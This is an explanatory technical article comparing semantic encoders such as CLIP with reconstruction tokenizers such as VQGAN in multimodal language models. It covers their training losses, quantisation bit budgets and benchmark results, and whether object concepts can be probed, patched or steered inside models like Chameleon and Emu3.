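# Semantic and reconstruction-trained visual encoders in multimodal models: how they represent objects and whether their concepts can be located and edited

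## The two kinds of encoder and the tests applied to them

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Language models process text as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, so a visual encoder must convert an image into a sequence of vectors before the model can use it. Researchers build visual encoders in two main ways. A semantic encoder is trained to capture what an image means. CLIP, the best-known one, learns to match photographs with their captions. A reconstruction tokenizer learns to compress an image into a list of code numbers from which a second network can rebuild the pixels.

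Suppose a user gives a multimodal model a photograph of a dog beside a red ball, asks which animal it shows, and gets the answer "a dog". Some internal state between the pixels and that word presumably represents the dog. A researcher may want to find that state, check that the answer depends on it, and change it so that the answer becomes "a cat" while the ball stays red. How far this works may depend on what the encoder learned to do. It may equally depend on whether the encoder rounds its output to a fixed list of codes, and on whether the language model was trained on text before images were added. These two factors tend to vary with the encoder's training, and published comparisons often change all three at once.

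### One photograph through a semantic encoder

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together. Many multimodal models use a version called ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which cuts the dog photograph into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide. It turns each of the 576 patches into a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes them all through a stack of transformer layers. In every layer, attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the patch over the ball ends up with some information about the dog, and the patches over the dog with some about the ball. One extra vector summarizes the whole image.

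The training loss looks only at the summary. For a batch of N photographs and their N captions, each network produces one vector per item and scales it to length 1. The dot product of an image vector u and a caption vector v is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *DiffCLIP* (2025) writes the loss out in full. It divides every similarity by a temperature τ, a small positive number, and turns the results into probabilities:

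p(caption i, given image i) = exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ)

The loss for image i is the negative logarithm of this probability. CLIP averages this loss over the batch, then computes the same average for captions, comparing each caption with every image in the batch. The contrastive loss is the mean of the two averages.

Suppose a batch has only two captions, and the dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a dog next to a red ball" and 0.10 with "a plate of pasta". Dividing these by a temperature of 0.07 gives scores of 4.29 and 1.43, so the correct caption gets a probability of about 0.95. The loss on this image is about 0.06, which leaves little for training to correct.

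Picking out the right caption is much harder in real batches. OpenAI's held 32,768 pairs, and if each of the 32,767 wrong captions had a similarity of 0.10, the right one would get a probability of only about 0.0005 at the same temperature. But CLIP also learns its temperature, and *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) gives the final value in two of OpenAI's models as 0.01. At that temperature, the same similarities would give the right caption a probability above 0.999 in the full batch, so a small gap between cosines can be decisive in a finished CLIP model.

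A detail lowers this loss only if it helps to tell the right caption from the others in the batch, so encoding the exact texture of the dog's coat does very little to lower it unless captions mention the texture. The loss also compares a single vector per image, so it trains the 576 patch vectors indirectly, through what they contribute to that vector. It doesn't require the patch vector over the ball to represent the ball, yet the patch vectors are what most multimodal models take from CLIP.

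SigLIP, a later encoder from Google that several of the models below use, also learns from images and captions but scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch. DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images alone. One copy of the network receives cropped and partly masked versions of a picture and learns to reproduce the output that a second copy gives for other views of the same picture. The second copy is a slowly updated average of the first. Any information DINOv2's vectors carry about dogs therefore comes from regularities among the images.

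### The same photograph through a reconstruction tokenizer

A reconstruction tokenizer consists of an encoder, a list of vectors called the codebook, and a decoder that reconstructs the image. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) introduced the basic design, called VQ-VAE. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) refined it into VQGAN, the type of tokenizer used in Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3.

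The encoder shrinks the photograph to a coarser grid with a vector z in each cell. Vector quantisation then replaces each z by the nearest entry in the codebook. In the notation of Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SoftVQ-VAE*, slightly simplified, the step is

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖, and the output is cₖ

where cⱼ is the j-th codebook entry and k is the code. Take a toy codebook with three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and let the encoder produce z = (0.9, 0.2) for the cell over the dog's ear. The distances are about 0.22, 1.20 and 0.50, so the cell gets code 1 and the decoder receives (1, 0). Had the encoder produced (0.8, 0.1) instead, the decoder would have received exactly the same thing. Whatever distinguished the two vectors is gone.

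Rounding causes a problem in training. A tiny change in z almost never changes which entry is nearest, so the gradient, the signal that tells the encoder how to adjust, is zero nearly everywhere. VQ-VAE gets round this with the straight-through estimator: it copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the rounding had not happened. That trains the encoder and the decoder but leaves the codebook with no signal at all, which is why the loss needs more than one term:

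L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − c‖² + β‖z − sg(c)‖²

Here x is the photograph, x̂ the rebuilt version, c the chosen codebook entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that whatever is inside it is treated as a constant. The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the encoder and decoder to copy the photograph faithfully. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this keeps the outputs from drifting too far from the codebook.

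In the toy case, the codebook and commitment terms both equal the squared distance, 0.05, before weighting, but they move different vectors. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the codebook loss moves the entry from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04). The commitment loss pulls the encoder output, (0.9, 0.2), toward the entry, usually more weakly. *VQRAE* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight of this loss, β, to 0.25. Many implementations drop the codebook term and instead set each entry to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

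No term in this loss refers to a dog, but the tokenizer may still learn about object categories indirectly, through human labels. VQGAN replaced the plain pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the two pictures using the internal features of another vision network, and added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real patches from rebuilt ones. *Emu3*'s tokenizer also uses both. The network behind a perceptual loss has often learned to classify photographs from human labels. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) warns that this supervision might leak into the codes, and its experiments on unsupervised learning omit the perceptual loss for that reason. If a probe finds object categories in a tokenizer of this family, those labels may be partly responsible.

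Reconstruction tokenizers compress images heavily. *MoMa* (2024) reports that Chameleon represents a 512-by-512-pixel image with 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192. Each code takes 13 bits, so the image takes about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes raw. *Emu3* (2024) reports 4,096 codes from a codebook of 32,768 for an image of the same size, or about 7.7 kilobytes. With so few bits, a reconstruction tokenizer keeps whatever most improves the rebuilt picture. CLIP turns a 336-by-336 colour image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, which together contain more numbers than the image itself. A semantic encoder therefore has room to keep a great deal, and what it discards depends more on its training loss than on its size.

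### How each output enters the language model

LLaVA is the standard example of the route for continuous vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) joined a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model already trained on text. CLIP's vectors and Vicuna's word vectors have different lengths and no common meaning, so the team put a projector between them. In the first version, the projector was a single matrix W, which turned the patch vectors Z into the vectors H = W·Z passed to the language model. The team first trained only W, on about 595,000 image-text pairs, until the frozen language model could produce the captions from the projected vectors. They then trained W and the language model together, with CLIP still frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network as its projector. According to *OnceSelect* (2026), this network takes the vectors from CLIP's second-to-last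 layer and maps them from 1,024 numbers to 4,096.

So the dog photograph becomes 576 visual tokens, which join the words of the question in the input sequence. Each token is a vector of the same length as a word vector, but it need not match the vector for "dog" or any other word.

Image codes instead enter the language model through its embedding table, which has one row for each vocabulary item and converts a word into a vector by looking up its row. Chameleon and Emu3 treat image codes as additional vocabulary. Chameleon's vocabulary of 65,536 items includes 8,192 image codes, and Emu3 enlarges the embedding layer of an otherwise ordinary language model to fit its codes. This also lets the model produce images. It predicts the next code just as it predicts the next word, and the tokenizer's decoder turns the finished list of codes into pixels.

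With this lookup, the language model receives only the index of a codebook entry, not the entry itself. In Emu3, a codebook entry has 4 numbers, while the row that replaces it in the embedding table has 4,096, all learned during the language model's own training. Two codes for nearly identical shades of brown may be close together in the codebook but start out as unrelated rows, so the language model has to learn any similarity between them. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead passes the codebook vectors themselves through a small adaptor network, so similar entries are still similar when they reach the language model.

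### The encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors

Chameleon-7B has 32 layers, and each position in the sequence has a vector at every layer. By layer 20, the vector at the position for the dog's ear differs from the one the encoder supplied, because attention has mixed in information from earlier positions and the model's other computations have changed it layer by layer. Papers use "visual token" or "image representation" for both vectors, which causes a lot of confusion.

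An encoder's output depends only on the image. In the language model's layers, the vector at the same position can also depend on the question if the question comes before the image. Liu and colleagues randomized this order when they trained LLaVA. Failing to find a concept at layer 20 of the language model therefore does not show that it was absent from the encoder's output, and finding it there does not show that the encoder's output represented it in the same form.

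In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) measured how well the vectors at image positions in Chameleon and Emu3 reflect the class of the animal in a photograph. In both models, the class shows up at these positions in early layers and fades beyond layer 10, although the input codes never change. It becomes prominent instead at the end-of-image token, [EOI], a special token that follows the image in the input. No visual encoder produces a vector for [EOI], and its starting vector is the same for every picture, so any information there about a particular picture was added by the language model. Findings at [EOI] therefore show how the language model gathers image content and are not direct evidence about the geometry of the codebook.

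### Six models and three factors

| Model | Training objective of the visual encoder | Quantised? | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Match captions (CLIP) | No | Pretrained on text (Vicuna) |
| Janus | Understanding: match captions (SigLIP). Generation: rebuild the image | Understanding: no. Generation: yes | Pretrained on text (DeepSeek-LLM) |
| VILA-U | Match captions and rebuild the image | Yes | Pretrained on text (LLaMA-2) |
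| Chameleon | Rebuild the image | Yes | Trained from scratch on text and images |
| Emu3 | Rebuild the image | Yes | Trained from scratch on text, images and video |
| BAGEL | Understanding: match captions (SigLIP2). Generation: rebuild the image | No | Pretrained on text (Qwen2.5) |

All of these except LLaVA are unified models, which both answer questions about images and generate them. Wu and colleagues gave Janus two encoders because they expected answering questions to need categories and attributes, and generating images to need local detail. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VILA-U*, trained a single encoder on both objectives, which makes it a text-aligned tokenizer. It starts from an encoder that already matches images to text and uses residual quantisation. This method chooses the codebook entry nearest to a vector, subtracts it, and quantises the remainder in the same way, so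 that 4 or 16 codes together represent the vector.

The last three columns show three factors that papers tend to conflate: the training objective, quantisation and the language model's history. LLaVA and Chameleon, the pair most often compared, differ in all three, so any one factor or a combination could explain a difference in their results. The less well-known VILA-U helps separate these factors because it quantises as Chameleon does but shares LLaVA's caption matching and pretrained language model. Where VILA-U behaves like LLaVA, quantisation alone cannot explain why Chameleon differs.

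*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAGEL, which separates a different pair of factors, reconstruction training and quantisation. BAGEL generates images through a variational autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild images through continuous vectors without a codebook, whereas VQGAN combines reconstruction training with quantisation. The table has no model that answers questions from pure reconstruction codes using a language model pretrained on text, and none that combines caption matching with a language model trained from scratch. The six models alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the encoder's training objective from the effect of whether the language model was pretrained on text.

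Model names can also mislead. Serra and colleagues' "LLaVA" is LLaVA-OneVision, a later model with a SigLIP encoder and the Qwen2 language model. It belongs in the same row as the original LLaVA by every criterion that matters here, but the two share no major component. Their architecture table also lists Janus's encoder as "VQ", which Janus uses to generate images. Janus uses SigLIP for images it has to answer questions about.

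The open models of 2025 and 2026 have largely stopped using codes learned from pixels alone for answering questions. In their January 2026 survey, *Compression Tells Intelligence*, Jin, Liu and colleagues find that continuous encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 dominate understanding, while codebooks remain central to generation. BAGEL also uses a continuous encoder for understanding, but it generates without a codebook. It is still used as a base for new work, including *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Li and colleagues, June 2026). Du and colleagues' VQRAE uses one pretrained semantic encoder to produce both continuous vectors for answering and codes for generating.

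Emu3's successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), keeps discrete codes and expands the codebook to 131,072 entries, but its tokenizer was also trained to match SigLIP features, and its language model started from Qwen3 instead of from scratch. Emu3.5 therefore differs from Emu3 in two of the table's three columns, although its developers still describe it as a native multimodal model. Results on Chameleon and Emu3 apply to a 2024 design and may not carry over to later models. Deng and colleagues note that the techniques behind the leading commercial systems, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, remain undisclosed.

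### Decodable, used, editable

A concept is decodable if a researcher can read it out of the model's internal vectors. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum. The researcher freezes the model, collects the vector x at one point in the network for, say, a thousand photographs with a dog and a thousand without, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the photographs with a dog and negative for the others. If the probe also works on photographs not used in the fitting, the vectors contain information about whether a dog is present.

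Serra and colleagues used a similar test that needs no fitting. For each photograph, they found the 30 others with the nearest vectors and calculated what share showed the same kind of animal. At [EOI] in Chameleon-7B, the share was above 0.4 after the first few layers, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for 100 equally common classes.

Decodability is a weak property. A reconstruction tokenizer's codes contain enough information to rebuild a photograph, so a sufficiently powerful probe could always detect a dog in it by reconstructing the image and running a classifier on the result. Success with a simple probe is more informative, so researchers prefer linear probes. A comparison between two encoders is fair only if both are tested with the same type of probe. Even then, the probe may rely on information that the model ignores, or on grass if most of the dogs in the sample are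 outdoors.

A concept is used if the model's output depends on the internal state that carries it. Reading the state can't establish this, so the researcher has to change the state and observe the output. Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the words after the image to [EOI], a technique known as attention knockout, and left everything else in place. Chameleon-7B's score on naming the animal fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model was using the class information at [EOI]. Other positions had failed the earlier reading test. One of them, the 32nd image token in Chameleon, draws a large share of the attention in some layers but carries almost no information about the class, which shows that heavy attention to a position doesn't prove that it holds the concept.

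Editability is the strictest of the three criteria. A concept is editable if changing the model's internal representation of it changes the output as intended. One way to test this is activation patching, which runs the same model twice. In the first run, the model gets a photograph of a camel, and the researcher saves the vector at one position and layer. In the second run, the model gets a photograph of an alligator, and the researcher replaces the vector at the same position and layer with the saved one, then lets the computation continue. If the answer changes from "alligator" to "camel", the vector at that position and layer was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

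Serra and colleagues did this at [EOI] using ten pairs of animals, with 100 photographs of each. At the best layers, the swap succeeded in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

"Succeeded" means that the model gave the new animal's name a higher probability than the old one's, so the test doesn't check the rest of the answer. The patch also carried over the whole vector, including the camel's desert and lighting. The result therefore shows that the animal's identity passes through [EOI], but not that anyone can change the animal and keep the background.

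Steering aims at that finer control. Instead of replacing a vector, the researcher adds something to it. A common recipe takes the average vector over photographs with a dog, subtracts the average over photographs without one, and treats the difference v as the direction for "dog". Then

x′ = x + αv

should strengthen the concept when α is positive and weaken it when α is negative. To remove the concept altogether, the researcher can subtract from x whatever part of it lies along v. The difficulty is the same as with probes: if dogs and grass went together in the sample, v contains both, and adding it may put the ball on a lawn. A convincing edit needs a measurement of what should have stayed the same as well as of what should have changed.

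Each test needs its own evidence, from the same model and preferably from the same layer, because passing one test does not imply passing another. A large enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output, so a successful edit does not prove that the model normally relies on that direction. A model may also use a concept in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

The methods also differ in whether they locate a concept as a direction or a position. Probes and steering locate it as a direction in the space of vectors, as do sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Patching and attention knockout locate it at a position in the sequence and a layer in the network. Serra and colleagues located animal identity in Chameleon at the [EOI] position, from roughly a third of the way through the layers, but did not identify which direction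 within that vector represents "camel". Conversely, a probe can find a dog direction at every patch of the photograph without showing which of those patches, if any, the answer depends on.

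## What the training objective keeps: theory and training comparisons

A probe can find a dog direction only if the encoder's output still distinguishes dogs from other things. Theory suggests that training an encoder to reconstruct pixels is a poor way to ensure this, and language models tend to answer questions less well from reconstruction codes than from CLIP's vectors. But some researchers attribute much of this gap to quantisation rather than the objective. A few recent comparisons separate the two effects by changing only the objective or only the quantiser.

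### The variance argument

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that an encoder trained to rebuild pixels first learns the features that explain most of the variation in pixels, and that the features useful for recognising objects explain little of it. Their analysis starts with a simple autoencoder, in which a linear encoder compresses each image into k numbers, a linear decoder rebuilds the image from them, and the loss is the squared pixel error. Principal component analysis minimises this loss by keeping the k directions in which the images vary most and dropping the rest.

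Suppose an image consisted of just two independent numbers: brightness, with a variance of 99, and category, with a variance of 1 (+1 for a dog, −1 for a cat). The autoencoder may keep only one number, which it measures along a direction at angle θ from the brightness axis. The average squared error of the rebuilt image is then

error = 100 − (99 cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 + 98 sin²θ

The error is smallest at θ = 0, where the code records only brightness. This code keeps 99% of the variance but contains no information about whether the image shows a dog or a cat, so no probe could do better than chance. A code that recorded only the category would allow perfect classification, but its reconstruction error would be 99 instead of 1. If the autoencoder could keep two numbers, it would lose nothing, but gradient descent would still learn brightness long before category, because a linear autoencoder learns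 high-variance directions faster.

To test the idea on photographs, Balestriero and LeCun used TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. They ranked the directions in pixel space by variance, projected every image onto some of them, and trained a classifier on the filtered images. With the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, the classifier reached a test accuracy of 45%. With the bottom directions, which explain only 20%, it reached 55%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.)

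So a direction's variance is a poor guide to how useful it is for classification. But the word "uninformative" in the paper's title overstates this. Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy, and a tokenizer that reproduced only the high-variance directions would still keep a lot of information about categories.

The conflict between the two tasks also depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun calculated how much of the class structure a linear autoencoder retains as k, the number of dimensions it keeps, grows. For images without a background, it retains most of the structure once k is about a fifth of the input's dimensions. For TinyImageNet, the retained share rises only in proportion to k, so the two tasks fully agree only when every dimension is kept. The conflict increases with finer classes and higher resolution. A photograph of a dog on a lawn is therefore difficult because the lawn accounts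 for much of the variance.

The theory is less conclusive for real tokenizers. It covers all of training only if the decoder is linear; for a deep decoder like VQGAN's, it covers only the start. The deep autoencoders in the paper's experiments learned the high-variance directions first, but they can learn the others too, given long enough training and enough capacity in the code. Masking parts of the input, as masked autoencoders do, can also push the encoder towards useful features, whereas adding Gaussian noise provably does not help in the linear case.

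The researchers also trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. The reconstruction loss barely depends on how well the encoder represents categories, so a second loss can add them with almost no reduction in reconstruction quality.

The analysis also assumes squared pixel error, while VQGAN and similar models add a perceptual loss and a discriminator. In the two-number example, suppose the network used for the perceptual loss responds 20 times as strongly to category as to brightness. Squaring gives category a weight of 400, so omitting it now adds 400 to the loss, while omitting brightness still adds 99. The one-number code should then record the category. Whether real perceptual losses have such a strong effect has to be tested, and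 it depends on what the perceptual network learned.

### What caption matching may discard

CLIP has the opposite bias. If captions never mention brightness, an encoder with limited capacity may discard it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *TokLIP* that CLIP often overlooks low-level structure and texture, which matter for generating images.

Training a decoder to rebuild images from the output of a frozen semantic encoder can show what information is missing. Du and colleagues report that this works, but loses some colour and texture. They list a system of this type, RAE, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy) of 19.2 decibels, compared with 20.0 for VQGAN, although RAE's decoder receives continuous vectors and VQGAN's receives only codes. RAE does much better on reconstruction FID (rFID), the usual statistical measure of realism, which compares the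 features of rebuilt and real images. It scores 0.49 and VQGAN 4.98, where lower is better. So a decoder can produce a realistic image from the frozen features, though its colours may be slightly wrong.

When Du and colleagues fine-tuned the semantic encoder for reconstruction while holding its output close to the original, the PSNR rose to 22.2, even with quantisation. Their language model scored about the same with the fine-tuned encoder as with RAE's features. Apparently, much of the missing detail could be restored with little change to the encoder's output, which fits the autoencoder experiment above.

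What a semantic encoder discards also depends on its training data. The vision encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, for instance, learned from documents and questions about images as well as captions, so the shapes of small letters affected its loss far more often than CLIP's.

### Changing the objective while keeping the quantiser

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained two versions of the tokenizer UniTok. Both turn a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 codes from a codebook of 16,384. The team trained the first version to reconstruct images and the second, text-aligned version to match them to captions as well. They then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model pretrained on text, to read and produce each version's codes.

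Adding the caption loss raised the language model's score on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, from 57.2 to 61.3. Image generation also improved slightly, but reconstruction got worse, with rFID rising from 1.86 to 2.23. Both versions used the same number of codes, codebook size and language model, so the four-point gain comes from the objective. The gain is also well above the noise, since the score changed by less than 1% when the team repeated another run with a new random seed.

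Four points may understate the objective's effect, because the version without captions was also trained with a perceptual loss and a DINOv2-based discriminator, which could have given it some semantic information. However, a semantic discriminator does not seem to help understanding much. In another tokenizer, GigaTok, replacing an ordinary discriminator with a DINO-based one improved rFID from 0.81 to 0.51, but the VQAv2 score fell from 52.3 to 51.3.

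Li and colleagues also looked at which caption words became easier to predict. They retrained the language models without the image-generation task to rule out its side effects. The caption loss still helped, and it helped far more with the names of objects than with colour names, function words or content words in general. For the photograph of the dog and the red ball, the codes would improve predictions of "dog" and "ball" more than predictions of "red". One would expect this if captions name objects more reliably than they describe them.

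None of the six models compared earlier pairs pure reconstruction codes with a language model pretrained on text, but Li and colleagues tested this pairing in the same study. As a check on their method, they attached Chameleon's tokenizer to Qwen3-8B and reached 67.3 on VQAv2. The original LLaVA-1.5, with CLIP and a 7-billion-parameter language model, scores 78.5. A pretrained language model is therefore not enough to bring Chameleon's codes up to LLaVA's level. However, the two systems also differed in training data and image resolution, so the 11-point difference does not measure the effect of the encoder alone.

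Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2025) varied the balance between the two objectives in *QLIP*. Their tokenizer reduces each patch vector to 28 numbers and keeps only the signs, which gives a 28-bit code without a learned codebook. The first stage of training combines caption matching with squared pixel error and leaves out the perceptual loss and the discriminator, so it is a closer test of the variance argument than UniTok.

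Accuracy here is the share of ImageNet images for which the model picked the correct class from 1,000 names by choosing the one whose text vector was closest to the image's vector. With equal weights on captions and pixels, accuracy was 75.1%, but the rebuilt images were poor, with a PSNR of 17.8. When the pixel loss had 1,000 times the weight of the caption loss, accuracy was still 74.3%, and PSNR reached 24.5, the same as with the pixel loss alone. At 10,000 times the weight, accuracy fell to 35.4% and the images were no better. These ratios are so large because the gradients of the two losses differ by orders of magnitude. An encoder can therefore satisfy both objectives almost fully over a wide range of weights.

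With no caption loss at all, accuracy was 0.1%, exactly what guessing would give. This figure is easy to misread. The model had never learned to match images to text, so it would have failed this test even if its vectors separated dogs from cats perfectly. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by putting the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and training the language model on their features:

| Encoder's training objective | Features given to the language model | GQA | POPE | TextVQA |
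|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | Second-to-last layer | 62.1 | 85.9 | 51.7 |
| Captions and pixels | Second-to-last layer | 61.2 | 86.1 | 51.1 |
| Captions and pixels | Last layer, before quantisation | 50.7 | 77.2 | 45.0 |
| Captions and pixels | After quantisation | 40.4 | 50.6 | 43.0 |
| Pixels only | Second-to-last layer | 50.8 | 78.3 | 43.8 |

GQA tests questions about objects and their relations, POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, and TextVQA tests questions about text in the scene. When the language model receives continuous vectors from the second-to-last layer, dropping the caption loss lowers the GQA score by about 10 points. Rounding cannot be the direct cause, since these features have not yet passed through the quantiser. The model still scores 78 on POPE with the pixel-only encoder, where guessing would give about 50, so the encoder's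 features do carry information about which objects are present.

Before quantisation, the encoder trained on both objectives loses a further 10 points on GQA between its second-to-last and last layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last layer specialises in reconstruction. After quantisation, GQA drops by another 10 points and POPE falls to chance. They attribute this to the quantiser, but the caption loss acts on a separate summary vector that never passes through the quantiser, so nothing in training directly pushes the codes to carry what captions describe.

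This also affects how to read QLIP's headline result, that it can replace CLIP in LLaVA with a loss of less than a point on VQAv2. That version feeds LLaVA continuous features from inside the encoder, so the result is evidence about the training objective, not the codes. To compare codes, Zhao and colleagues trained the same type of image generator on QLIP's codes and on those of a similar tokenizer trained without caption matching. On GenEval, which checks whether generated pictures contain what the prompt describes, the score was 0.48 with QLIP's codes and 0.31 with the other tokenizer's. Caption matching therefore affects the codes, although LLaVA could make little use of them.

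### Changing the number of bits while keeping the objective

A codebook with C entries can distinguish C possibilities, so one code carries at most log₂ C bits. If each patch gets L codes, its bit budget is

B = L · log₂ C

With 16,384 (2¹⁴) entries per codebook, one code per patch gives 14 bits and eight codes give 112. Getting 112 bits from a single code would take a codebook of 2¹¹² entries, far too many to store. Adding codes therefore takes much less storage than enlarging the codebook for the same increase in bits per patch. A continuous vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits, though much of that is probably redundant.

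Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, used this to isolate quantisation. They froze the Qwen3-VL encoder and trained quantisers to reproduce its features, with no pixel loss anywhere. A language model, Qwen3-1.7B, then received only the indices of the codes and had to learn a new embedding for each. The team compared three ways of using several codes per patch. One is residual quantisation, as in VILA-U. Product quantisation cuts the vector into segments and gives each its own code. The team's own method, factorized quantisation, makes several different projections of the whole vector and quantises each of them. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

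| Codes per patch | Bits per patch | Plain | Residual | Product | Factorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 51.2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 28 | – | 59.8 | 57.5 | – |
| 4 | 56 | – | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 112 | – | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 224 | – | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

The average was 64.6 with the original continuous features. The encoder and its training were the same throughout, so quantisation alone accounts for the 13-point loss at 14 bits. At 112 bits, the loss is less than a point with any of the three methods. At 224 bits, factorized quantisation scores slightly higher than the continuous features, but the margin is too small to mean much.

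At 14 bits, the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell 46%, from 676 to 367. The score on MMStar, which tests general visual understanding, fell only 12%, from 45.8 to 40.5.

The two-number example helps explain why. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve and each bit of the code can describe either brightness or category. Successive brightness bits reduce the squared error in brightness from 99 to about 36, 12, 3.4 and 0.9, while one category bit removes an error of 1. The first four bits therefore go to brightness, and the fifth goes to category, since another brightness bit would remove only 0.7. With the perceptual weight of 400, category would get the first bit. The objective determines the order in which information is kept, and the number of bits determines how much of it is kept. Object categories presumably rank high in a semantic encoder's features and the shapes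 of small letters rank low, in which case having few bits would hurt reading most.

The OneRec Team at Kuaishou (2026), in *Kelix Technical Report*, found much the same with a different encoder and procedure. The team trained the encoder and quantiser together through a small language model's prediction loss. With one 16-bit code per patch, the average on three text-heavy benchmarks was 66.5, compared with 78.0 for continuous features. Splitting the same 65,536 codebook entries into eight codebooks of 8,192 gave each patch eight 13-bit codes, or 104 bits in total, and raised the average to 76.8. Doubling the single codebook to 131,072 entries, which adds one bit per patch, raised it only to 67.1.

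The bit count is only an upper limit on what the codes carry, and some methods fall well short of it. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, a variant of vector quantisation called SimVQ scored 41.9 at 14 bits, 9 points below the plain version with the same number of bits. In *Kelix Technical Report*, a residual quantiser with three 13-bit codes scored 60.3 on OCRBench, against 66.0 for a single 16-bit code, although it had more than twice as many bits. This result conflicts with the good results for residual quantisation in the table above, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

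Zou and colleagues repeated their test with two other encoders, raising the budget from 14 to 112 bits. The average rose from 38.7 to 61.1 for MoonViT-v2 and from 44.7 to 53.9 for SigLIP2. They give no continuous scores for these encoders in the same setting, so it isn't clear how much of the loss the extra bits recovered.

All these benchmarks measure how useful the codes are to a language model, not whether anyone can locate a concept in them. Even if a model names the dog equally well from 112-bit codes and from continuous features, its score doesn't show whether the dog corresponds to one of the eight codes in each patch or to a combination spread over all eight codes and many patches. Extra codes might make a concept harder to edit, since a researcher would have to change several of them consistently.

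### Is quantisation to blame?

Du and colleagues think quantisation is a large part of the problem. They compared three kinds of visual input using LLaVA-1.5's training recipe. On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, VQGAN's codes scored 38.2, codes trained to reproduce a semantic encoder's features scored 57.8, and RAE's continuous semantic features scored 70.0. They attribute the gap between the first two scores to the pixel objective and the gap between the last two to quantisation error.

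These figures come from three separate systems, so neither gap isolates a single cause. The experiment with the frozen Qwen3-VL encoder tests the second gap better, and it partly supports Du and colleagues, since rounding a semantic feature to one small code loses a lot. But the loss nearly disappears with eight codes, so it comes from having too few bits, not from using discrete codes. Du and colleagues' TextVQA results fit this explanation. Semantic training raised the codes' score only from 46.8 to 48.2, while continuous features reached 61.7. Reading text seems to need more bits than either set of codes provided.

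Zou and colleagues also argue that quantisation error, the distance between a feature and its rounded version, is the wrong thing to measure. They trained a residual quantiser with eight codes and gave the language model only four of them. Leaving out the first code, which holds the coarse part of the feature, produced nine times the error of leaving out the last one but a slightly higher average score (60.7 against 59.3), with both versions using 56 bits per patch. The language model receives only the indices and can learn whatever they imply about the image, so a large error is weak evidence that meaning has been lost.

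The bit budget cannot explain everything either. Emu3 uses 15 bits for every 8-by-8-pixel area, or 60 bits for the 16-by-16 area that one patch covers in Zou and colleagues' experiment. Their semantic codes came within about two points of continuous features at 56 bits, so Emu3's budget looks adequate by that standard. Yet their full-scale model, which uses 224 bits per patch, scores 59% higher than Emu3 on an average of nine benchmarks. The likelier causes are Emu3's reconstruction objective, its language model's lack of text pretraining, and its training data. Chameleon uses only 13 bits for the same area, so it may be limited both by too few bits and by an objective that uses them to encode appearance.

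Lin and colleagues argue that tokenizers such as VILA-U suffer from a conflict between reconstruction and caption matching, and also lose meaning when they quantise semantic features. As evidence, they compare each tokenizer's features with those of the SigLIP encoder it started from. The average cosine similarity is 0.75 for VILA-U and 0.83 for their own TokLIP. But TokLIP's training includes a loss that pulls its summary vector towards SigLIP's, so a closer match is to be expected. The comparison also can't separate the effect of conflicting objectives from that of quantisation, because VILA-U has both. QLIP's results suggest that the conflict is manageable with the right loss weights.

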